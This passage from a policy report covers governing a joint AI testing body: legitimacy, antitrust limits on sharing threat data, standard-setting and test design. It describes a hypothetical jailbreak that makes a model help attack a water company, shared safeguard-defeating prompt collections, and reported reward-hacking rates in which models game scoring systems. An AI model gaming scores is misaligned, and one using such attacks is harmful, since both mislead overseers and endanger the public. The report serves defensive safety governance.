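In *The Behavioral Dimension of Governing Interorganizational Goal-Directed Networks* (2011), Angel Saz-Carranza and Sonia Ospina examined what such a leader does from day to day in four American immigration networks. They found a tension between unity and diversity. Members had to agree enough to act together, but their differences also made them useful to each other. NAO staff managed this tension by building relationships between members, framing issues in ways that different members could support, and strengthening members' ability to contribute. The director of an AI body might frame a test of whether models help with cyberattacks as a way to protect every developer's customers, so that companies with different views about catastrophic risk could all support it.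 But unity may be harder to achieve among AI developers, because they compete for the same customers and immigration groups usually don't.

### What to do first

The wood-products study suggests giving members something useful before seeking publicity. A shared definition of a safety incident would be a good first product, since developers could finish it in months. It would also give their representatives practice settling disagreements before they face one about a failed test.

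An AI body shouldn't copy Alphanet completely, though. The wood-products networks existed to help their members, whereas an AI reviewer exists largely to reassure or warn other people. If it admits outsiders only after its members are comfortable, the members will already have chosen the tests. It would be better to give outsiders seats from the start, but postpone press launches and grand claims until the body has done some work. *The Long and Winding Road* (Verleye, Perks et al., 2019) identifies "courting" and "demonstrating commitment" as ways to build legitimacy both between partners and with outsiders. The founders of a testing body could demonstrate commitment by submitting their own models first and publishing what the reviewers found.

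The body needs outsiders of at least two kinds. Some should come from organisations whose cooperation it needs, such as a government centre that would act on its findings. Others should represent people who could be harmed by a bad decision but have no other way to influence it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, had difficulty with both groups. In October 2002 its board decided to phase out five directors elected by the public. Wagner (2002), in *Some Say ICANN Loses Legitimacy*, considered this less important than complaints from national domain registries and regional address registries, because ICANN's authority depended on the registries' cooperation.

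ICANN survived both complaints, so a body can lose some legitimacy and keep operating once enough people depend on it. A new AI body won't have that protection. Its public directors need enough votes to affect decisions. They should also be people whose resignation in protest would draw attention, which is less likely if they depend on the developers for research funding or have no following of their own.

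### What to publish, and what to do about dissent

The founders should decide what the body will publish before it has any results, because members want confidentiality and outsiders want to see everything. If they wait, each developer will argue for an exception when its own model does badly. For example, if two of ten reviewed models fail and developers can veto publication of their own results, the public may see only the eight passes and have no way to tell that any model failed.

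A reasonable minimum would be to publish the following for every review, whatever its outcome:

- which dangers the reviewers tested for, and which they left out
- how long they had and what access the developer gave them
- the result, and whether the developer disputes it
- who paid for the review and where the reviewers worked before

The body can withhold secret test questions and details that would help an attacker, as long as it says it has done so. It should also publish the number of reviews it has started, so outsiders can tell if one disappears.

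Dissent will be easier to handle if the body separates objections to its methods from objections to a particular result. A developer that thinks a test is unfair should say so before the body tests its model. Afterwards, it should be able to appeal only if the staff didn't follow the method or made a factual mistake. When directors disagree about a finding, the minority should be able to publish a short statement. This may make the body look less united, but readers who know that directors can object publicly have more reason to trust a finding that none of them disputes.

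Disputes that members can't settle internally may end up in court, and the damage can be severe, as it was for AFRINIC, the non-profit that allocates internet addresses across Africa. AFRINIC is incorporated in Mauritius, so Mauritian law governs it and it has no international immunity. Tanaka (2026) reports that it had to operate without a board after a series of lawsuits by Cloud Innovation, a broker of internet addresses registered in the Seychelles. According to *AFRINIC Crisis*, by the South African internet providers' association ISPA, the registry has also faced allegations of corruption. It has had no functioning board or chief executive since 2023, when the courts put it into receivership.

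Network operators in Africa couldn't leave AFRINIC because it is their only source of internet addresses. AI developers could leave a voluntary body, so it would be less likely to deadlock in this way but more likely to collapse. The founders should choose the country of incorporation with lawsuits in mind, require members to try arbitration before suing, and appoint people in advance who can keep essential work going if the board can't meet.

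### Signs that acceptance is failing

Members rarely say that they have stopped believing in an administrative body, but their behavior can show it. Suominen reports that Gebert-Persson and her co-authors treat low commitment as a sign of weak pragmatic legitimacy, and a lack of dedication or belief in the cause as a sign of weak moral legitimacy. Most of the behavior that suggests either problem also has an innocent explanation, which staff should rule out first.

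| Side | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Members | They send junior people who can't make decisions | The agenda has become routine |
| Members | They attend meetings but take on no work | The staff are doing too much themselves |
| Members | They talk to each other only when the staff arrange it | The current work doesn't require more contact |
| Outsiders | Governments and customers repeat the tests | They are checking for different dangers |
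| Outsiders | Public directors resign or stop attending | They have too little time or support |
| Outsiders | Critics stop sending objections | The body has dealt with their complaints |

The last sign is easy to misread. A critic who still sends detailed objections probably thinks the body might listen. One who has stopped writing may have given up on the body and gone to journalists or legislators instead. Staff can find out why critics stopped by calling a few of them each year.

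Members' and outsiders' acceptance can also move in opposite directions. If developers are increasingly content while public directors are resigning, the developers may be capturing the body. If outsiders praise it while developers send fewer engineers, it may be following the same path as Betanet. An overall satisfaction score would hide these differences, so the body should report members' and outsiders' views separately. It should also record attendance and the seniority of representatives from its first meeting, because a decline is hard to spot without a baseline.

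### Can a respected body make things worse?

Critics of voluntary oversight have a serious objection to this advice. A body that looks legitimate may protect weak practice, because people who believe somebody competent is checking will check less themselves. According to one of the two research traditions that Suchman reviewed, managers can obtain legitimacy by using the right symbols. An independent-looking board and a well-designed report cost less than a good test. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, is a well-known example of a body that had standing but poor results.

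The danger is greater if the joint body's checks replace better ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and the joint body detects 3 of them, while a government centre working alone would detect 8.

| Who checks the models | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| The joint body alone | 7 |
| The government centre alone | 2 |
| Both, if their mistakes are unrelated | 1.4 on average |

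Even this weak body does some good if nobody else is checking, or if the government centre continues as before. But if the government closes its centre because the industry seems to be handling the problem, the number of dangerous models released rises from 2 to 7. A pass from the joint body is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, since it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7% (7 of the 97 models that pass).

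Member satisfaction doesn't resolve this objection, because a network that works well for its members may still fail the public. Provan discusses this mismatch in *Do Networks Really Work* (2020).

Defenders can reply that a body nobody accepts would protect the public even less, because developers wouldn't give it access to their models and nobody would act on its warnings. Provan and Kenis expect members to leave or reduce their contributions when a network lacks internal legitimacy for long. On this view, the body needs some acceptance before it can become good at its job, and a weak first test is acceptable if a better one follows.

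The reply is right that acceptance is necessary, but it gives no reason to expect the better test. Members who are happy with a lenient reviewer have little incentive to improve it. The body would therefore need evidence of its competence that doesn't depend on how it looks. Outsiders could prepare models with hidden dangerous behaviour, mix them in with ordinary submissions and publish how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer that caught only 3 out of 10 would quickly be embarrassed, while catching 9 would justify more confidence. It wouldn't justify complete confidence, because a reviewer whose true detection rate is below 60% could still catch 9 by luck.

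Planted models would be expensive to prepare, and reviewers might learn to recognise them. But the results would give governments a better reason to rely on the body than its list of directors does. Until those results exist, a government that already tests models should keep doing so, even if the new body appears respectable.

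## Sharing information within competition law

A joint body must comply with competition law even if every developer accepts it. Developers need to warn each other about dangers, but companies that discuss their products in private can also use those discussions to agree to compete less. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, called this tension significant and underexplored. It became a public dispute five years later, after the head of Anthropic asked the US government to relax the rules.

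### Why talks between competitors are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes two ways courts decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. They treat price fixing, dividing up markets and bare agreements to limit output as illegal "per se", without asking whether the particular agreement did any harm. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, where the plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would also have achieved it.

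Courts usually judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, but the exchange can also become evidence of a secret agreement. Suppose two developers tell each other that they plan to launch in May, and both then launch in July. Even if they had separate reasons for the delay, they will have trouble convincing a jury of that.

A safety motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants can't use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a stronger defense if they showed that their joint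 work produces something no company could produce alone, such as comparable test results.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case normally recover three times their losses. Developers therefore have to consider possible lawsuits from customers and competitors as well as from the government.

### Four activities, in order of risk

| Activity | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Low | Each company still decides alone what to do |
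| Agreeing test methods | Low to moderate | The method may favour some companies' products |
| Agreeing release conditions | High | Members can delay or block products together |
| Agreeing to slow development | Highest | Members limit output directly |

Sharing threat data has the clearest official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies meant technical details, such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it, and not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. But the exemption wouldn't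 cover a warning about biological weapons, and the Act has an expiry date, so anyone relying on it should check that it is still in force.

A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is much like the signature of a cyberattack, but a warning about what a model can do is harder to classify. If a developer tells its competitors that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, it warns them of a danger but also reveals roughly how good its next product is.

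Test methods are less sensitive as long as each company remains free to release what it likes. Release conditions limit that freedom. An agreement to require a certain safeguard for models with a certain capability resembles an ordinary product standard. If members also agree to wait 60 days after every test, or let a committee of competitors decide when each model may go on sale, the arrangement begins to resemble a production quota.

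A developer can slow down on its own, but developers that agree to slow down together are limiting output. Holland & Knight's lawyers think a safety justification is unlikely to save such an agreement if a court classifies it as a bare restriction. They contrast it with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Felstead (2026) raised the same problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

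### What the research and standards acts protect

Congress has reduced these risks for some kinds of joint work. It passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, three years before the chipmakers founded SEMATECH, and extended it to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages.

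Joint research into how to test AI models would probably qualify. But the act doesn't cover exchanges about costs, sales or prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need. It also excludes most agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. That leaves most of a slowdown unprotected, because each developer would be promising to limit its own research. Holland & Knight's lawyers therefore describe the act as only partial protection for pacing.

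In 2004 Congress extended the same two advantages to organisations that develop voluntary standards, including when they check whether products meet them. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal and decisions by consensus. A closed group of three developers would struggle to meet these conditions, so the protection gives founders a good reason to open a standards body to outsiders early. It doesn't cover the member companies or their conversations with each other, and a developer that misused a standards committee would still face triple damages.

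### The European guidelines

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation explain how it applies to competitors. The Commission distinguishes restrictions "by object", which are so likely to do harm that the Commission needn't prove any effects, from restrictions "by effect". Exchanges about future prices, production or product features are the most likely to count as restrictions by object. A company can be liable just for listening, since the Commission presumes that it will use what it hears unless it objects. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition.

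The guidelines are less strict about standards. An agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use the standard on fair terms.

Technical cooperation can turn into collusion, as a case about diesel cars shows. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Engineers from the three companies had met regularly to discuss exhaust-cleaning systems, and the companies had agreed not to compete to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as standardising tank filler necks. The carmakers held back a cleaner product, whereas AI developers presumably want to make their models safer. Even so, developers who agree on a common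 level of safety could also come to an understanding that nobody will exceed it. Any joint standard should therefore be an explicit minimum.

### What a neutral body changes

A neutral body lowers the risk of breaching competition law because each developer reports to it separately, and it passes on only what the others need to protect themselves. The people who attend its meetings should be security researchers, not staff who set prices or plan launches. A small company where one person does both jobs could send an outside expert. A lawyer should approve the agenda and attend the meeting, with the authority to stop any discussion of release dates. The body should also keep minutes. A plaintiff may obtain them, but developers that have complied with the law are better off with a written record than with conflicting memories.

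An average protects confidential data less well when few developers contribute to it. Suppose three developers each report how many serious attacks they suffered last month, and the body publishes an average of 40. A developer that suffered 20 can work out that the other two suffered 100 between them. If one of those two shares its figure, the first developer can work out the third's as well. American antitrust agencies used to accept surveys of hospital prices and wages if a third party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, at least five hospitals contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. Three developers would have been too few to meet these conditions. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can extract more from such data.

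Using an intermediary doesn't make an exchange of information between competitors legal. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent US appeals court decisions about software that recommends prices to competing companies. Both decisions depended on whether the software pooled the companies' non-public information. In February 2026 the UK's competition authority began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. A testing body that told each developer when the others planned to launch would raise the same concern, however independent its staff were.

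### One vulnerability, from discovery to alert

Suppose developer A finds a series of prompts that makes its model help with an attack on a water company. The prompts work in 8 of 10 attempts. Developer A suspects they would also work on models from developers B and C. All three belong to a body with an agreed procedure for sharing information.

1. A's security staff write a report. A's lawyer checks that it falls within the agreement and removes the launch date of the model, the name of the customer who noticed the problem and the cost of fixing it.
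2. A sends the report to the body through an encrypted system. Two analysts can open it, and the body's own lawyer checks it again.
3. The analysts try the prompts on B's and C's models, with the permission that both companies gave when they joined. The attack works 6 times out of 10 on B's model and never on C's.
4. The body sends B an urgent alert and C a routine one. Both contain the prompts, a suggested defence and the purposes for which the recipient may use them.
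5. B decides for itself whether to block the prompts, retrain the model or postpone a release. The body asks only whether B has fixed the problem.
6. The body records who received what and when, and deletes its working copies after an agreed period. If the law requires A to report the incident to a government, A does so separately.

| Information | The body | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
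| Success rate on A's model | Yes | No | No |
| Success rate on B's model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success rate on C's model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A's identity | Yes | No | No |
| A's launch date | No | No | No |
| Whether B postpones a release | No | Yes | No |

The alert includes the prompts, which are the most dangerous information, because B can't test a defence without them. Competition law is a reason to withhold commercial information, not technical detail, although security may be a reason to limit who sees the prompts. A's anonymity is also weak, since B can narrow the sender down to A or C. In a group this small, leaving out A's plans is more important than hiding its name.

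The body must also avoid adding advice that turns an alert into an agreement. It can tell B, "This attack works on your model," and leave B to decide what to do. If it instead recommended that all members postpone their next release, and they all did, a plaintiff could reasonably ask whether they had agreed to postpone.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers set up in 2023, already runs an exchange like this. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced their voluntary agreement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025 in its *Publications*. It had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers, which suggests how long even a narrow agreement takes. It had also tried simpler exchanges,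 such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways to defeat models' safeguards.

The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including evaluating models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A recipient may use a competitor's report to find safety gaps in its own model, but not to make the model more competitive. This limit is sensible but hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns that a rival's model has a new ability can't forget it when planning the next product.

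In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum had used some of this information to write guidance and build datasets for testing how models respond to dangerous requests. Only members had taken part so far, but the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

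The update doesn't include the number of exchanges, delivery times or the number of flaws that members fixed. The Forum's claim that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" may well be true, but outsiders can't tell how many improvements there were. The Forum could publish the yearly number of exchanges, the median time from report to alert and the share of flaws that recipients fixed without revealing anything about an individual company.

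The Forum's experience shows that rivals can share threat data without a special exemption, though they would like more certainty. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what existing antitrust and export control law allows companies to share.

### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted AI companies to coordinate on more than threat data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, he proposed that those in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress (Amodei, 2026). He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

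According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three companies could discuss it without a waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was speaking about talks, whereas Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of development.

Speaking in a personal capacity on 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since the regulation would keep newcomers out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Mondaq quotes him as saying. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had called competition between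 developers "pretty ferocious", citing their almost weekly releases. An agreement to slow down would reduce the competition he praised.

The Justice Department was more welcoming but also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could allow developers to coordinate on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. According to Mondaq, the department was also considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under the previous administration, agreed that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption.

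Developers can also ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. ProMarket recommended this route for a joint AI security coalition, partly to keep the coalition from becoming a front for a cartel. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room to coordinate than the dispute suggests. But a letter or a guideline can't stop a private lawsuit, and US officials' assurances don't bind the European Commission.

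The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new case alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that they publicly supported the same idea.

Efforts in Congress to create an exemption predate Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Congress was still negotiating the year-end defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the exemption had not become law by that route. Democrats will control both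 chambers from January, so if the exemption fails this year, it will face new committee leaders.

Much of the dispute is about how far a waiver would reach. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) described companies seeking a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, which is very different from protecting certain conversations. Existing law probably already allows those conversations, so a narrow waiver would add little besides certainty. A slowdown would need much more than guidance. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the same limit on every developer, since companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved in this direction with five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems improving themselves.

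### Do safety rules shut out rivals?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few large companies writing them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". Gomez competes with the companies he criticised, so he has an interest in the outcome too, but experience in other industries gives good reason to worry.

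In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a model American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and won the vote by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield the leading maker of steel pipes from antitrust liability. The debate about whether burning plastic gave off toxic fumes was real, but it didn't excuse packing the meeting.

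A neutral body can itself be liable under competition law. In 1982 the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit that writes safety codes. An executive of a dominant manufacturer sat on one of its committees and helped arrange a letter from the society suggesting that a competitor's boiler safety device broke the code. The manufacturer's sales staff showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society responsible for what its volunteers did in its name, even though it gained nothing.

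The strength of Gomez's charge depends on the activity. Sharing threat data excludes nobody if outsiders can get the same warnings, but alerts sent only to members leave Cohere's customers exposed and give the members a selling point. The body should therefore send urgent alerts to any developer whose models are at risk, if that developer accepts the same confidentiality rules.

Expensive tests can exclude small companies. If a required test costs $2 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on each test, while one with $100 million spends 2%. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would help, as would exempting models clearly less capable than those already on the market.

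A slowdown is less straightforward. If only the largest developers slowed down, smaller ones could catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want, so the leaders would have a reason to seek limits on everyone else too. Amodei's essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, favours regulating all US frontier companies because regulation would also reach those unwilling to cooperate. This is a legitimate safety argument, since a model's danger doesn't depend on who builds it, but a company protecting its lead would propose the same thing. Regulators can partly separate the two motives by basing the limits on what a model can do, so that newcomers face them only when their models become as dangerous as the leaders'.

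## Setting shared standards and running joint tests

Competition law pushes a joint body towards open procedures and explicit minimum standards, but it doesn't determine what the minimum should be or how to check it. If a standard only requires developers to "test for dangerous biological capabilities", each can comply with a different test. Someone still has to choose the questions, the software and the number of attempts.

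### From a problem to a written standard

Writing a standard starts with its scope: which danger it covers, which models it applies to, and what decision the results should inform. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write standards for testing and incident reporting, set qualifications for auditors, and define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. These tasks need different experts, so a small staff should probably begin with one. Each standard also needs a subject narrow enough for experts to debate usefully, such as how to test whether a model can break into a company's network without human help, rather than "cyber safety" as a whole.

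A small group then writes a draft. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' non-profit that runs the exchange of threat data, held regular meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies. These meetings helped produce three short papers, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. In December 2024 the Forum published definitions of the different kinds of biological safety test. In March 2025 it proposed three tiers for sharing the results: public, trusted experts only, and nobody outside the company. In May it described an "emerging industry consensus" on a threshold at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

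The order was sensible, because people who haven't agreed on what a test is will struggle to agree on what counts as failing it. The Frontier Model Forum also followed its general papers on safety frameworks with longer technical reports. Its website lists four published between April and August 2025, on assessing capabilities, setting risk thresholds, reducing risks and using outside assessors. A fifth, on cyber risks, came out in February 2026. The Forum worked quickly, but the reports are guidance on good practice rather than binding rules.

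The drafters should publish the text and give people who weren't involved in writing it a fixed period to point out mistakes. They should reply in writing to every substantial objection. The replies matter more than the length of the period, because drafters who have to explain why they rejected an objection will sometimes find that they can't. If the subject is dangerous, they can publish the method and show the test questions only to vetted reviewers.

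Standards bodies usually seek consensus before they vote, but consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A lone company can therefore object without stopping the work, although the chair has to decide whether its objection is substantial. To pass ISO's formal vote, a draft then needs two thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. The engineers who write internet standards use "rough consensus", in which the chair judges whether the group has dealt with an objection, not just how many people share it.

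Trial use can reveal problems that a committee would miss. In April 2024 MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, released a trial version of a safety benchmark for chatbots. It contained about 43,000 prompts but covered only seven of the 13 kinds of hazard that MLCommons had identified, and the consortium warned people not to use it to judge real systems. The first full version, AILuminate, followed eight months later with 12 kinds of hazard and 24,000 prompts. A written standard could be tried out in a similar way by giving the same draft to two testers; if they run noticeably different tests, the draft is too vague.

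### Why agreement tends to weaken the rule

Companies that must all agree often settle on whatever the most reluctant company can accept. Suppose five developers are deciding how many hours of expert testing every new model should receive. Their upper limits are 400, 300, 200, 100 and 40 hours, and each would vote for any requirement up to its own limit.

| Voting rule | Votes needed | Strictest requirement that can pass |
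|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 5 | 40 hours |
| Two thirds | 4 | 100 hours |
| Simple majority | 3 | 200 hours |

A majority vote seems much better in theory, but two of the five companies would be outvoted and could leave, because membership is voluntary. If both left, the 200-hour rule would cover only the other three, and the two companies that cared least about testing would have no rule. Whether this is an improvement depends on how dangerous those two companies' models are.

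The body could get around this problem by writing more than one level into the standard. All five developers could commit to 40 hours, and three of them could publicly commit to 200. Customers and governments could then see which level each company had chosen, which would give the reluctant ones some reason to move up. The body could also raise the lower level on a timetable agreed at the start, since companies tend to accept a burden more easily when it is two years away. However, a company at the lower level can still advertise that it "meets the standard", so the body should require it to name the level.

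Vague wording can also weaken a standard. A company that dislikes a 200-hour rule may agree to "appropriate testing by qualified experts", which could mean 200 hours or an afternoon. Chairs are tempted to accept such phrases because they end the argument. Recording the disagreement and adopting a low number is usually better, because everyone can then see that the standard is weak.

### A revision cycle that keeps up

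ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, and ISO reviews them at least every five years. That is too slow for tests of AI models. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, for example, uses unfamiliar puzzle games to study how well models explore and plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, scored 7.8% on it. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions, and far higher under different ones. If a committee had started writing a harder test after the first score, it would still have been deciding the test's scope when the second came out.

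Evaluators that don't answer to a committee can replace their tests quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index built from nine tests and lists 14 others as "legacy", several of which are earlier editions of current tests. A joint body can't replace its tests so freely, because companies may have made commitments that refer to a particular test.

The body can divide each standard into a main text that should stay stable and an annex that has to change. The main text would name the danger, the people who decide, and the form in which developers report results, and the members would review it once a year. The annex would contain the test questions and the software version, and the staff could change it every quarter after consulting a technical panel. The 13 weeks in a quarter allow two weeks to settle the scope of a change, four to draft it, three for comments,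 one for a vote and three for trial use. This schedule is tight, but each revision changes only the annex.

Replacing tests on a fixed calendar is safer than waiting until a test looks too easy. Suppose the best score on a test rises by five points a month, and the body considers the test useless above 80%. If a replacement takes three months, work has to begin when the score reaches 65%. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped from below 10% to above 60% between two models, so a body that waited for 65% would have had almost no warning. The body should therefore always be preparing a harder version.

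MLPerf, an older set of MLCommons benchmarks, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. MLCommons publishes new results for each of the main benchmarks about twice a year, and adds or retires tests between rounds. When a safety test changes, the staff should run the old and new versions on the same few models. If a model scores 70% on the old version and 40% on the new one, readers will know not to treat a 40% score next year as a decline. The body should also give each version an expiry date, so that nobody can keep citing a pass on an obsolete one.

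The Frontier Model Forum could benefit from such a rule. The titles of four of its issue briefs begin with "Preliminary", and its list of publications up to July 2026 shows no second edition of any of them. Companies can't tell how long they should rely on a preliminary definition, though the Forum may have judged, perhaps rightly, that new subjects were more urgent.

### Designing the test

A joint test needs a threat model, a description of who might do harm with an AI model, what they would try to do, and what skills and equipment they already have. A test that assumes a hobbyist with no laboratory should look quite different from one that assumes a trained biologist stuck on a particular step. If the threat model is vague, people can agree on the score and still disagree about whether it is alarming.

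The test items follow from the threat model. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with money from a fund that the Forum supports. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in laboratory work with viruses and include original photographs and microscope images that an AI model is unlikely to have seen in training. The test suits a threat model in which somebody has a laboratory but lacks experience. It would reveal little about whether that person could obtain the virus.

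Tests with secret questions need a custodian, because a model that has trained on the questions can answer from memory. SecureBio's test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers but not to everyone. Another project from the same fund produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. According to the Forum's annual report, their release was awaiting a review of whether the information was hazardous. MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts hidden and uses the rest for practice, so a model that does much better on the practice half has probably learned those prompts.

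Test questions gradually stop being secret even when the body holding them is careful, because a tester normally has to send them to a model running on the developer's own computers. Suppose the body has 1,000 secret questions and uses 200 fresh ones for each new model. A developer that releases four models a year will have received all 1,000 after 15 months. The body therefore has to add about 800 questions a year. The developer should also promise not to keep the questions, though the body can't easily check this.

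The next choice is the level of access, which determines what a test can show. A tester can use the finished product, the model without its outer filters, or the model together with a record of its private reasoning. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some of the filters to see how the models themselves would behave. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, warn that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Quoting the results as a description of ChatGPT would therefore be unfair to OpenAI, though testing only ChatGPT would not show what a model might do if the filters failed.

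Testers also have to decide how much effort to spend on elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester has a 5% chance of seeing a success in one attempt and a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one in 20. A real attacker would probably keep trying, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model is safe. The standard should fix the number of attempts, the hours of expert time and the tools available, because otherwise a developer could pass by hiring a tester who gives up early.

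Scoring can be the weakest part of a test. Models sometimes exploit gaps in the scoring system to get a high mark without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in an assessment by the testing company Gray Swan, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the higher rate, a high score could mean very little. The scorers therefore need to read a sample of what the models did as well as count the passes.

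Automatic graders make mistakes too. In one of OpenAI's tests in the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's Claude models appeared to resist attacks less well than OpenAI's o3, but researchers found that the models were about equal after accounting for the grader's errors. Small samples can also mislead. If one model misbehaves in 9 of 100 runs and another in 5, the difference could easily be chance.

The developer should see the results before publication, because it may know that a setting was wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged their results in advance to avoid serious misunderstandings. In a joint programme, ten working days would probably be enough for a developer to point out factual errors, provided it can't use the time to negotiate a better score. The body can then publish in tiers like those the Forum proposed, giving the public the headline result and method and reserving the hazardous details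 for a few experts. The decision about how a bad result should affect the model's release is separate, and the testers shouldn't make it alone.

### Why one body has to fix the harness

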